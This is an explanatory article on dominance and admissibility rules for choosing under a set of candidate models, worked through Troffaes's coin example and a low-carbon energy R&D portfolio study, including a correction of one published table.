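# Dominance and admissibility rules for acting under a set of candidate models

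## What is the problem of acting on several models at once?

Dominance and admissibility rules are decision-theory principles for an agent (a person, committee or machine) that takes several models of its situation seriously but has no agreed weights for them. The rules eliminate the options that can be rejected given the whole set of models, and leave the choice among the rest open. Versions of the idea have appeared in economics and statistics since the early 1950s, under so many names that two papers about the same rule can look unrelated.

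Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary decision theory. An option is anything the agent can choose, such as a single act, a portfolio of investments, or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control and that affects how the choice turns out. An option and a state together produce an outcome, and the outcome's value, or utility, is a number that measures how good it is.

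The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the walker should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is taking the umbrella.

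That advice reverses if the probability of rain drops to 0.4, because leaving the umbrella is then worth 6, more than taking it. It also reverses if the probability stays at 0.6 but the values change. In the encyclopedia's second version of the case, carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8. The outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4.

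A model is a candidate account of either how likely outcomes are or how good they are. A world model is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a reward function scores them. An agent with one of each can calculate the expected value of every option and rank the options. An agent with a set of models takes several candidates seriously without assigning them weights. It gets a separate ranking from each, and the rankings may differ in which option comes first.

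### Where sets of models come from

Experts disagree, and often nobody can tell which of them is right. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo studied how a government should divide research money among five low-carbon energy technologies. Three teams, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and the research institute FEEM, had separately asked specialists how far research spending would reduce the cost of each technology. Baker and colleagues turned the answers into three probability distributions, one per team, and calculated the expected cost of meeting a 2°C climate target under each. Under the Massachusetts distribution, the cheapest of the 243 possible portfolios has an expected cost of about $15.1 trillion, while the portfolio that is cheapest under both the Harvard and FEEM distributions costs $20.0 trillion. Under the FEEM distribution, the first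 portfolio costs $25.4 trillion and the second $22.7 trillion. A follow-up, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022), considered rival economic models of climate policy as well as rival experts.

A single source of evidence can also be too limited to determine a precise probability. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis on climate decisions, Bradley reports a scale of how much a scientist may be able to state about an uncertain quantity. The scale runs from a full probability distribution down to upper and lower bounds, then an order of magnitude, then only the direction of change, and finally nothing useful. Someone who has only bounds on a probability has a set of world models, one for each value between the bounds. Such a set is called a credal set if it contains its own boundary and every weighted average of its members.

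Machine learning produces sets of models almost as a by-product. Training a network involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets its starting values, and networks trained with different choices can fit the same data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports stress tests of predictors that did equally well on ordinary test data. These tests check how a predictor behaves under conditions that matter in practice. In every application examined, the predictors behaved differently from one another, depending on choices as trivial as the seed. Their ordinary test scores therefore gave no reason to prefer one over another.

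The same thing happens with reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score an AI system's answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models fitted to the same preference data scored the same responses to the same prompts. The variance of their scores ran from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on each of four benchmark datasets. That figure probably overstates the disagreement that matters for choice. Comparisons between pairs of answers determine only the difference between two scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt a few points higher than another does and still rank the answers identically. Disagreement about the ranking matters more, and it can grow. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reward models that perform alike on their training data can assign sharply different rewards once further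 training moves the AI system's answers away from the kind those data covered.

Ten reward models that differ because the data were limited are rival estimates of one target. But a set of reward functions can also reflect people who want different things, and then more data would not shrink it to a single member. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits ensembles of up to eight reward models to datasets of human votes on which of two answers was better, and compares each ensemble with an idealised single model that always picks the majority's answer. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the split of votes on new prompts noticeably better than the single model could, and the members of an ensemble ranked answers in distinct ways. Such sets are also familiar outside AI. *Fortifying Critical Infrastructure Networks with Multicriteria Portfolio Decision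 Analysis* (2025), which is applied to railway stations in Finland, compares portfolios under every feasible weighting of the criteria because the planners' preferences do not single out one weighting.

There are good reasons to keep world models and reward functions apart, even though both give every option a number and so look the same in the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues separate them because experts can judge what a decision would lead to, but preferences over those results are up to policy makers. They also expect trouble from a set that mixes the two, because one portfolio might beat another on grounds of belief and a third on grounds of value, and so few portfolios might be ruled out that the analysis would give little guidance. Reward functions may also use different units. Multiplying every value in a reward function by ten doesn't change how it ranks the options, as the Stanford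 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of utilities in general, so a score of 10 from one reward function need not mean the same as a score of 10 from another. World models that share a single scale of value do not have this problem.

### Six options and a coin

A small example from Troffaes (2007), *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates most of the difficulties. An agent must choose among six options before a coin is tossed, knowing only that the probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Payoffs are in units of value, so for any given p the agent should compare the options by expected value.

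| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | At p = 0.28 | At p = 0.50 | At p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 2.88 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 2.78 |

The agent can look for options that are bad however the coin lands without using any probabilities. One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. For example, option 3 would statewise dominate a seventh option that paid 2.9 on heads and 1.8 on tails, because option 3 pays more in both states. An option is statewise admissible if no other available option statewise dominates it.

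All six of Troffaes's options pass. We can check this without comparing all fifteen pairs by listing the options from highest to lowest heads payoff: 6, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Their tails payoffs in that order are −0.3, 0, 2, 2.35, 3 and 4, which rise at every step. So any option that pays more than another on heads pays less on tails.

Comparing options state by state is safe only if the choice doesn't influence the state. Troffaes assumes it doesn't, which is harmless for a coin toss but would be badly wrong in the energy problem. If the states are "solar power turns out cheap" and "solar power turns out expensive", cutting the research budget saves money in both. Cutting therefore statewise dominates spending, even though the spending is meant to make the cheap state more likely. Baker and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting the probabilities of outcomes depend on the portfolio, which still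 leaves expected values well defined.

Philosophers disagree about a harder case, Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has already put money in a closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would also take an extra $1,000. Taking the extra $1,000 is better in each state, but agents who take it mostly find the box empty. Causal decision theorists follow statewise dominance and take the $1,000, while evidential decision theorists leave it because they treat the choice as evidence about what is in the box.

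Statewise dominance does not help with the coin problem, so the agent might settle on one value of p, the probability of heads, and maximise expected value. Options 2 and 3 have equal expected values when 4 − 4p = 2 + p, or p = 2/5, and options 3 and 1 when 2 + p = 4p, or p = 2/3. Option 2 is therefore best when p is below 2/5, option 3 between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 from 2/3 to the top of the range at 0.70. Option 6 would overtake option 1 only above p = 3/4, which the agent's information excludes. Options 4 and 5 are not best at any probability, though option 5 falls only 0.05 short of options 2 and 3 at p = 2/5.

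The agent can thus arrive at any of the three answers by guessing a probability consistent with everything it knows. A guess of 0.39 leads to option 2, a guess of 0.41 to option 3, and a guess of 0.67 to option 1. Troffaes calls any particular probability chosen this way "necessarily arbitrary", and the loss from a bad guess is not small. If the agent guesses 0.67 and the true probability is 0.28, option 1 brings an expected 1.12, where option 2 would have brought 2.88. Option 3 is best over the widest stretch of the range, but this counts in its favour only if the values of p within the range are about equally likely, and the agent has no evidence for that further assumption.

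### Filtering and ranking

Maximising expected value under a chosen p is a ranking rule. It ranks all the options, so there is always a best one or several that tie. Statewise dominance is a filter, which removes the options that fail a test without ranking those that pass. How many it removes depends on the case, and it removes none of the six coin options.

Belief dominance is a stronger filter because it compares expected values under each model in the set instead of payoffs in each state, but it too may leave several options. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage. Ranking rules give a decision maker "fully ordered sets of solutions", but researchers disagree about which rule to use, so whoever picks the rule has already made much of the decision. Bradley suggests more broadly that under severe uncertainty, rationality can perhaps only rule some options out. The drawback is that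 a committee with one budget and five remaining portfolios still has to choose among them.

Two options can both survive a filter without being tied in a ranking, as a small change in the payoffs shows. At p = 2/5, options 2 and 3 tie at 2.4. Adding 0.01 to both payoffs of option 2 makes it strictly better, so an agent who maximises expected value at that p must take it. Under statewise dominance, both options remain after the same change. Option 2 now pays 0.01 on heads and 4.01 on tails, while option 3 still pays 3 and 2, so neither dominates the other.

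## Which options does belief dominance remove?

All six coin options passed the statewise test, but belief dominance removes two of them. It removes an option when a single other option has an expected value at least as high under every model in the set and higher under at least one model. Economists had already studied versions of this relation under names such as admissibility and Knightian decision making. Baker and colleagues named it belief dominance and restated it in a form that policy analysts can use in calculations.

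Their definition begins with the expected value of an option x under one model f:

V(x, f) = ∫ U(z) f(z | x) dz

Here z is an outcome, U(z) is its value, and f(z | x) is the probability of z under the model if the agent chooses x. If Φ is the set of models, x belief-dominates another option x′ over Φ when

V(x, f) ≥ V(x′, f) for every f in Φ, and V(x, f) > V(x′, f) for at least one f in Φ.

The non-dominated set contains every option that no other available option belief-dominates.

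In the coin problem, each value of p from 0.28 to 0.70 is a model. Across that range, option 4 is worth at most 2.30 and option 5 is always worth 2.35, so belief dominance removes option 4. Option 1 is worth more than option 6 by 4p − (4.4p − 0.3) = 0.3 − 0.4p. This difference stays positive, falling from 0.188 at p = 0.28 to 0.02 at p = 0.70, so belief dominance also removes option 6.

Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain because the ranking of every pair reverses somewhere inside the range. As p rises, option 3 overtakes option 5 at 0.35 and option 2 at 0.40. Option 5 overtakes option 2 at about 0.41. Option 1 overtakes option 2 at 0.50, option 5 at about 0.59 and option 3 at about 0.67.

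### Chains, gaps and mixtures

Belief dominance is transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, because under every model A is worth at least as much as B, which is worth at least as much as C, and A is strictly better than C wherever it is strictly better than B. With finitely many options, a chain in which each option is dominated by the next cannot return to an earlier option, so it must end at an option that nothing dominates. At least one option therefore always remains, every removed option is dominated by one that remains, and an analyst can remove dominated options in any order and reach the same set.

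The relation is also incomplete, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked. Option 2 is ahead of option 1 by 1.76 at p = 0.28 but behind it by 1.60 at p = 0.70, so neither dominates the other.

There are infinitely many values of p between 0.28 and 0.70, but an analyst only has to compare the options at the two ends. Every value in between is a mixture, or weighted average, of the end values, and dominance over finitely many models extends to all their mixtures. The proof takes two lines:

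Let f = λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ, where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and sum to 1.

Then V(x, f) − V(x′, f) = Σ λᵢ [V(x, fᵢ) − V(x′, fᵢ)] ≥ 0, because no term in the sum is negative.

The strict inequality also carries over, because each original model is a mixture with all the weight on one member. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2016), in *Finding common ground when experts disagree*, an early working paper on the energy study, state the result as a theorem and include the converse. A committee can therefore reject a dominated option without agreeing how far to trust each expert. Adding a plain weighted average of the existing models to the set also doesn't change which options are dominated.

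The theorem covers only mixtures that give each model a single weight throughout. Someone who trusts Harvard's experts on solar power and FEEM's on nuclear power has a model that is generally not a mixture of the two teams' models. A portfolio that is dominated under both teams' models might not be dominated under this person's model.

An analyst who finds the best option under each model separately can miss options that are best under a mixture of models. If the coin agent had just two models, p = 0.28 and p = 0.70, this method would find options 2 and 1 but miss option 3, which is best when the two models get roughly equal weight. Belief dominance keeps option 3. The non-dominated set contains every option that is best under some mixture that gives every model some weight. Baker and colleagues first state this without the condition on weights, then include the condition in a later theorem.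 It is needed because an option can tie with a rival for best under every model that has weight but do worse than that rival under a model that has none, and the option is then dominated.

### Pareto dominance and stochastic dominance

Two older kinds of dominance have the same logical form as belief dominance but apply to different disagreements. Pareto dominance compares options on several criteria. One power station Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on cost, safety and reliability and better on at least one of them. A planner can then reject the worse station without deciding how much money safety is worth.

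Stochastic dominance compares probability distributions of payoffs across a range of attitudes to risk. Suppose the coin payoffs are sums of money and the agent knows the coin is fair. A certain payment of 2 has the same average as a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, but everyone who dislikes risk prefers the certain payment. The payment therefore has second-order dominance over the bet, which covers all utility functions that rise with money at a diminishing rate. It does not have first-order dominance, which covers every utility function that rises with money, because someone who enjoys risk would take the bet.

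Belief dominance holds values and attitudes to risk fixed and varies only the probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as for Pareto dominance, so an analyst can treat each model as a criterion and use any algorithm that finds Pareto-dominated options. Iancu and Trichakis (2013) call their version of the idea Pareto efficiency. Baker and colleagues think that name is imprecise because it blurs their distinction between experts' beliefs and policy makers' preferences.

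Belief dominance is more closely linked to the Pareto principle for groups, under which a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Baker and colleagues cite a proof by Danan and others (2016) that, for people who share preferences but hold different beliefs, a social preference satisfies a version of this principle if and only if it amounts to belief dominance over everyone's pooled beliefs.

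### Adding and dropping models

Belief dominance usually removes fewer options when the set of models is larger, because a rival has to match an option under more models to remove it. If the coin agent knew that p lay between 0.45 and 0.60, option 3 would be best throughout the range and would remove the other five. The actual range of 0.28 to 0.70 leaves four options. A range of 0.20 to 0.80 would leave all six, since option 4 beats option 5 when p is below 0.26 and option 6 beats option 1 when p is above 0.75.

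Ties create an exception, because a larger set of models can then leave fewer options. Suppose the agent has a single model, p = 0.4. Options 2 and 3 tie at 2.4, ahead of the other four, so both survive. If the agent adds a second model, p = 0.5, option 3 is worth 2.5 under it and option 2 only 2.0. Option 3 ties with option 2 under the first model and beats it under the second, so it removes option 2 and is the only option left.

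In general, an added model can remove a surviving option only if some rival ties with that option under every model already in the set. Such ties are unlikely when the values come from detailed simulations, but more likely when the options differ only in a way that none of the existing models accounts for.

### The energy study

The coin problem has one uncertain quantity, and the energy study has eight. They are the future costs of solar panels, nuclear fission, carbon capture and storage, electricity from biomass (bio-electricity) and liquid biofuels, plus an efficiency figure for each of the last three. A government can fund research on each technology at a low, mid or high level for 20 years, which gives 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. The levels mean very different sums for different technologies, in millions of dollars a year:

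| Technology | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1.7 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 6.2 | 19.2 | 178.3 |
| Carbon capture and storage | 5.3 | 17.1 | 168.1 |
| Bio-electricity | 1.4 | 3.0 | 16.9 |
| Liquid biofuels | 1.4 | 3.7 | 20.3 |

Baker and colleagues took their probabilities from the three teams' expert elicitations, which are surveys of specialists. They used GCAM, an integrated assessment model that simulates the economy, energy system and climate together, to turn technology costs into a cost for society. They drew 1,000 random combinations of the eight quantities and ran GCAM on each to find the cost of holding greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, their version of the 2°C target.

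Repeating those runs for every portfolio and every team would have taken too much computing, so Baker and colleagues reused the same 1,000 results and changed only their probabilities, a technique called importance sampling. A portfolio's expected cost under a team's distribution is the weighted average of the 1,000 costs plus four times the research budget. The factor of four allows for the possibility that public research money costs society more than the amount spent.

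The costs are less certain for two reasons. The Harvard distributions did not separate bio-electricity from biofuels, so Baker and colleagues assumed that investment was split evenly between them. Checks on the importance sampling were satisfactory, except possibly for the efficiencies of biofuels and carbon capture under the Massachusetts distribution.

One portfolio dominates another if its expected cost is no higher under any team's distribution and lower under at least one. Baker and colleagues compared all 243 portfolios and reported 13 as non-dominated. The table gives the expected costs of these 13 in billions of 2005 dollars. It omits bio-electricity because all 13 fund it at the high level. The last column comes from *Finding Common Ground When Experts Disagree* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2017), a later working paper on the same study.

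| Portfolio | Solar / nuclear / biofuels / carbon capture | Harvard | FEEM | Massachusetts | Combined (2017 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low / mid / mid / low | 22,671 | 25,442 | 15,142 | 21,491 |
| 2 | low / mid / mid / mid | 21,806 | 24,434 | 15,213 | 20,912 |
| 3 | mid / mid / mid / mid | 21,659 | 24,379 | 15,528 | 21,144 |
| 4 | low / mid / high / mid | 21,654 | 24,188 | 15,720 | 20,768 |
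| 5 | mid / mid / high / mid | 21,513 | 24,163 | 16,162 | 20,922 |
| 6 | low / high / mid / low | 22,744 | 25,468 | 15,153 | 21,334 |
| 7 | low / high / low / mid | 21,417 | 24,307 | 20,029 | 21,135 |
| 8 | low / high / mid / mid | 21,929 | 24,525 | 15,301 | 20,838 |
| 9 | mid / high / mid / mid | 21,741 | 24,548 | 15,509 | 21,084 |
| 10 | low / high / high / mid | 21,770 | 24,327 | 15,509 | 20,736 |
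| 11 | mid / high / high / mid | 21,588 | 24,345 | 15,813 | 20,889 |
| 12 | high / mid / low / high | 21,325 | 22,747 | 20,003 | 21,136 |
| 13 | high / high / low / high | 21,581 | 22,901 | 19,324 | 21,320 |

### Ten survivors or thirteen?

Belief dominance removes portfolios 6, 7 and 8 and leaves the other ten. Each of the three costs more than another portfolio under all three teams' distributions. Portfolio 6 costs more than portfolio 1 by $73 billion, $26 billion and $11 billion. Portfolio 7 costs more than portfolio 12 by $92 billion, $1,560 billion and $26 billion, and portfolio 8 costs more than portfolio 2 by $123 billion, $91 billion and $88 billion. These gaps are too large to come from rounding to the nearest billion.

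The 2017 working paper suggests why the three portfolios were included. It lists the same 13 portfolios with the same costs but tests them under four models, and none of the three is dominated once the fourth model, called Combined, is included. Under Combined, portfolio 6 is cheaper than 1, portfolio 8 is cheaper than 2, and portfolio 7 is cheaper than 12 by $1 billion out of about $21 trillion. The accepted manuscript of the 2020 article has no Combined column, but the caption of its cost table still refers to "the four sets of beliefs". The authors most likely dropped the fourth model without rerunning the test.

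Combined added three portfolios to the non-dominated set, although it was built entirely from the three teams' distributions. A plain average of those distributions could not have added any, because a portfolio that is dominated under every distribution is also dominated under any mixture of them. With equal weights, for example, portfolio 1 costs about $21,085 billion and portfolio 6 about $21,122 billion, so portfolio 1 is still cheaper. But Baker and colleagues averaged the distributions and then smoothed the result with a fitted curve, and they note that Combined is therefore not a simple mixture.

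The 2016 working paper also uses four models but lists only ten portfolios. Its list differs from the ten that pass under three models because it includes portfolio 8 and omits portfolio 9. It also omits portfolios 6 and 7. Based on the costs printed in 2017, all three omitted portfolios should have been included, so the 2016 list seems incomplete.

Ten is the correct count for the three teams, as long as the four-model calculation was correct and there are no exact ties. Each of the 230 portfolios outside the table was dominated by one of the 13 under four models. When Combined is dropped, each remains dominated by the same rival unless the two tie under all three remaining models.

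Baker and colleagues describe portfolios 6 to 10 as non-dominated but not the cheapest under any weighting of the teams. The correction also narrows this claim to portfolios 9 and 10.

The table also shows how much each team contributes to the disagreement. Without the Massachusetts distribution, portfolio 12 is cheapest under both remaining distributions, so belief dominance removes all the others. If we treat the rounded costs as exact, eight portfolios remain without FEEM's distribution and seven remain without Harvard's.

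Belief dominance makes no allowance for error in the expected costs, so a difference of $1 billion can keep a portfolio from being removed just as a difference of $1 trillion can. This is a weakness when those costs are estimates from 1,000 simulation runs. An analyst could require a minimum gap before counting one portfolio as better, but would then have to choose its size.

### Core, exterior and borderline investments

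Even ten portfolios may be too many for a committee to discuss one by one, so Baker and colleagues look at what the non-dominated portfolios have in common. They use an idea from Robust Portfolio Modeling, which Liesiö, Mild and Salo developed in 2007 and 2008 for choosing sets of projects when project scores and criteria weights are uncertain. The method classifies an investment as core if it appears in every non-dominated portfolio, exterior if it appears in none, and borderline if it appears in some but not all.

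The energy study has 15 possible investments, one for each technology at each funding level. High funding for bio-electricity is the only core investment. Low and mid funding for bio-electricity and low funding for nuclear power are exterior. The other 11 are borderline. These results are the same whether there are 10 or 13 survivors, so the error in the table does not affect them.

A committee that rejects high bio-electricity funding is therefore choosing a dominated portfolio, whichever team it trusts. Some non-dominated portfolio would cost no more under any team's distribution and less under at least one. But a portfolio can include the core, avoid the exterior and still be dominated. Of the 54 portfolios that meet both conditions, with high bio-electricity funding and mid or high nuclear funding, 44 are dominated under the three teams' distributions.

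The 2017 working paper also uses the Core Index, which is the share of non-dominated portfolios that contain a given investment. Taking the investment with the highest index for each technology gives low solar, high nuclear, mid biofuels, high bio-electricity and mid carbon capture. This combination is portfolio 8, which portfolio 2 dominates under the three teams' distributions. The two differ only in nuclear funding, which is mid in portfolio 2. Removing the three failed portfolios lowers the index for high nuclear funding from 7 in 13 to 4 in 10 and makes mid funding the more common choice. The index gives every surviving portfolio equal weight, however good or bad it is, so a few extra portfolios can change which investment has the highest index.

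Core and exterior investments keep their status when models are dropped. Leaving aside ties, dropping a model can only shrink the set of surviving portfolios, so an investment that was in all of them, or in none, still is. Liesiö and Salo proved a result of this kind in 2012. Baker and colleagues conclude that a committee can act on the core now without worrying that better information will overturn that decision, and that further research should concentrate on the borderline investments. This guarantee holds if the new information rules out some of the existing models, but not if it shows that the truth lay outside the set.

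Adding a model can shrink the core, because the new surviving portfolios may lack an investment that was in it. With only the Harvard and FEEM distributions, portfolio 12 is the sole survivor, so everything in it is core, including high solar funding and high carbon capture funding. When the Massachusetts distribution is added, nine more portfolios survive, and only high bio-electricity funding stays in the core. If the models differ enough, there may be no core.

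Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, used a wider range of models. They paired the three teams' distributions with three models of the economic damage from climate change (DICE, FUND and PAGE), which gave nine combinations. They also counted damage from warming as part of the cost and replaced the fixed climate target with a carbon tax. Under a tax of $125 a tonne, 16 of the 243 portfolios were non-dominated. The number rose to 37 under a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy, because the damage models' results differ more when emissions are higher.

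Under the $125 tax, every survivor still included high bio-electricity funding. Every survivor also included high solar funding, which had been borderline in the earlier study. Unless there were ties, adding models to an unchanged problem could not have moved solar funding into the core, so the new policy and the new costs must have mattered too. Nuclear power became more contentious, with almost every weighting of the three teams favouring high nuclear funding under DICE and mid funding under FUND and PAGE. At the warming this policy allows, extra emissions do the most damage in DICE, which makes expensive research more worthwhile.

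Belief dominance also cannot correct an error that all the models share. The three teams published their elicitations between 2008 and 2014, and Kanyako and colleagues cite later work showing that recent expert elicitations underestimated progress in solar power and overestimated it in nuclear power. GCAM may also bias the results toward nuclear power, since Baker and colleagues note that it tends to favour nuclear power more than most comparable models. The case against low nuclear funding holds for every weighting of the three teams, but could still be wrong if all three were too optimistic about nuclear power.

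## How do E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance differ?

Belief dominance is closely related to three rules from the theory of imprecise probabilities, the part of statistics that works with sets of probability distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974, and the statistician Peter Walley argued for maximality in a 1991 book. Interval dominance is a rougher test that uses only the highest and lowest expected value of each option. All three rules filter the options, and each gives a different answer to the coin problem.

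Let x be the option under test, y any rival, and V(x, f) the expected value of x under a model f, as before. The definitions differ in how freely the model may change:

E-admissibility keeps x if there is one model f such that V(x, f) ≥ V(y, f) for every y.

Maximality keeps x if, for every y, there is a model f such that V(x, f) ≥ V(y, f).

Interval dominance keeps x if, for every y, there are models f and g such that V(x, f) ≥ V(y, g).

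E-admissibility requires a single model that ranks x first or joint first. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, some model ranks x at least as high, and that model can differ from rival to rival. Interval dominance keeps x if its highest value is at least as high as every rival's lowest, even when those values come from different models.

It follows that every E-admissible option is maximal, because the model that ranks x first will serve against each rival in turn. Every maximal option also passes interval dominance, because f and g may be the same model. Troffaes proves both inclusions for credal sets in general. In the coin problem, where the probability of heads p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, both are strict:

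| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.80 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.88 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.70 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.30 | removes | removes | removes |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | keeps | keeps | removes |
| 6 | 0.93 | 2.78 | keeps | removes | removes |

Interval dominance keeps option 6 because it ignores that all the options depend on the same coin. Option 6 is worth 2.78 at p = 0.70, more than the 1.12 that option 1 is worth at p = 0.28. But the coin cannot have both probabilities, and option 1 is worth more than option 6 at every p in the range. Interval dominance is still useful to an analyst who has only a published range for each option and doesn't know which model produced each end.

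Maximality and belief dominance can disagree only when options tie. Maximality removes an option only if some rival is strictly better under every model, whereas belief dominance removes it if a rival is strictly better under at least one model and no worse under the others. In the earlier case with the models p = 0.4 and p = 0.5, belief dominance removes option 2, but maximality and E-admissibility keep it because it ties with option 3 under the first model. Adding a model can never remove an option under any of the three rules in this section, but these rules may keep an option that is never better than a rival and sometimes worse. Troffaes reduces this problem by removing statewise dominated options first.

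### Why maximality keeps option 5

Option 2 is worth more than option 5 when p is below about 0.41, and option 3 is worth more than option 5 when p is above 0.35. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two options beats option 5 at every p, and option 5 is never best. But neither beats it at every p, so option 5 passes the maximality test.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, call maximality a local rule and E-admissibility a global one, drawing on a 2003 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Levi. Maximality compares two options regardless of what else is available, whereas E-admissibility depends on the full set of options. In one example, option 5 is E-admissible when the only alternative is option 2 or option 3, but not when both are available. Eliminating options through pairwise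 comparisons therefore doesn't always produce the E-admissible set.

Troffaes gives a reason to side with E-admissibility here, which is that the agent can draw lots. Suppose it chooses option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5:

On heads, the draw is worth 1/5 × 0 + 4/5 × 3 = 2.4.

On tails, the draw is worth 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 2 = 2.4.

This mixture beats option 5 by 0.05 in both states, and so under every model. Any probability of option 2 between about 12% and 23% gives a mixture that beats option 5 throughout the range of p. Troffaes concludes that option 5 should perhaps not count as optimal.

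No mixture of options can be better than an E-admissible option under every model. If x is best under some model f, then every option in the mixture is worth at most V(x, f) under f, so the mixture, whose value is their weighted average, is too.

### The same gap in the energy study

The three rules also give different results in the energy study, where three teams of experts supply the models and lower costs are better. If every weighting of the teams counts as a model, eight portfolios are E-admissible based on the printed costs: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 11, 12 and 13. Maximality keeps those eight plus portfolios 9 and 10, the same ten that belief dominance keeps.

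Interval dominance removes none of the 13 portfolios in the table, not even the three that belief dominance rejects. It removes a portfolio only if another portfolio's highest cost is below that portfolio's lowest cost. Portfolio 12 has the lowest maximum cost, about $22.7 trillion, but all 13 portfolios cost less than $20.1 trillion under the Massachusetts distribution. When the overall level of costs varies this much between models, interval dominance can remove almost nothing, even if one portfolio is cheaper than another under every model.

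Portfolios 9 and 10 are in the same position as option 5. No single portfolio is cheaper than either of them under all three teams' distributions, but an even mixture of portfolios 2 and 4 is cheaper than both (costs in billions of dollars):

| | Harvard | FEEM | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of 2 and 4 | 21,730 | 24,311 | 15,467 |
| Portfolio 9 | 21,741 | 24,548 | 15,509 |
| Portfolio 10 | 21,770 | 24,327 | 15,509 |

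On its own, portfolio 2 costs more than portfolios 9 and 10 under the Harvard distribution, and portfolio 4 costs more than both under the Massachusetts one. The mixture's smallest advantage is $11 billion, about 0.05% of the total. That is a small margin for simulated costs, so the practical case against portfolio 9 is weaker than the theoretical one.

### Can a decision maker really use a mixture?

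In one sense anybody can randomise between options, because drawing lots is easy. Some options can also be divided. If options 2 and 3 were bets the agent could buy in fractions, a fifth of one and four fifths of the other would pay exactly 2.4 without any draw, provided value rises in proportion to the payoff.

On the other hand, an agent that draws lots ends up with option 2 or option 3, and either may turn out worse than option 5. If the draw selects option 2 and the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. The agent may also want to switch after the draw, since option 2 is worth only 1.20 at p = 0.70 and the certain 2.35 may still be available. The mixture is worth 2.4 only to an agent that will act on the draw whatever the result.

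The calculation also assumes that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, trace this assumption through the standard theory of choice with sets of probabilities and argue that it is too restrictive. Their main evidence is Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a higher average and a 1% risk of nothing, yet accept the extra risk when both alternatives are already gambles. No single assignment of values to the prizes fits both choices. Someone who cares about certainty could reasonably prefer option 5 to the mixture. Expected utility theorists would reply that such preferences are mistaken, and that the units of value in the coin problem already include the agent's attitude to risk.

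In the energy study, a mixture would be an odd policy. Portfolios 2 and 4 differ only in biofuels, so mixing them would mean tossing a coin to decide whether to spend $3.7 million or $20.3 million a year on biofuel research. The government could instead spend the midpoint, $12 million, but that would be a new portfolio, not a mixture. The study did not estimate its expected cost, which could be above or below the average for portfolios 2 and 4.

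Baker and colleagues consider keeping options like these a strength of belief dominance. In their 2016 summary, they argue that looking beyond the options that are optimal for some specific beliefs uncovers other defensible solutions, and in the published article they add that this leaves stakeholders room to negotiate. The coin problem partly supports them. Suppose one committee member believes p = 0.28 and another believes p = 0.70. Option 5 is worth 2.35 to both, while option 3 is worth only 2.28 to the first, so option 5 could be a reasonable compromise. But the mixture of options 2 and 3 is worth 2.4 to both, so the committee has good reason to keep option 5 if it refuses to draw lots, but little reason otherwise.

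### When the two rules agree

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, because any model under which x is at least as good as the other option is also a model under which x is best.

They also agree if the set of options is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the models form a credal set. Jansen and colleagues credit this result to Walley. One way to see why it holds is to use the minimax theorem from game theory, which gives, for any option x:

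min over f of max over y of [V(y, f) − V(x, f)] = max over y of min over f of [V(y, f) − V(x, f)]

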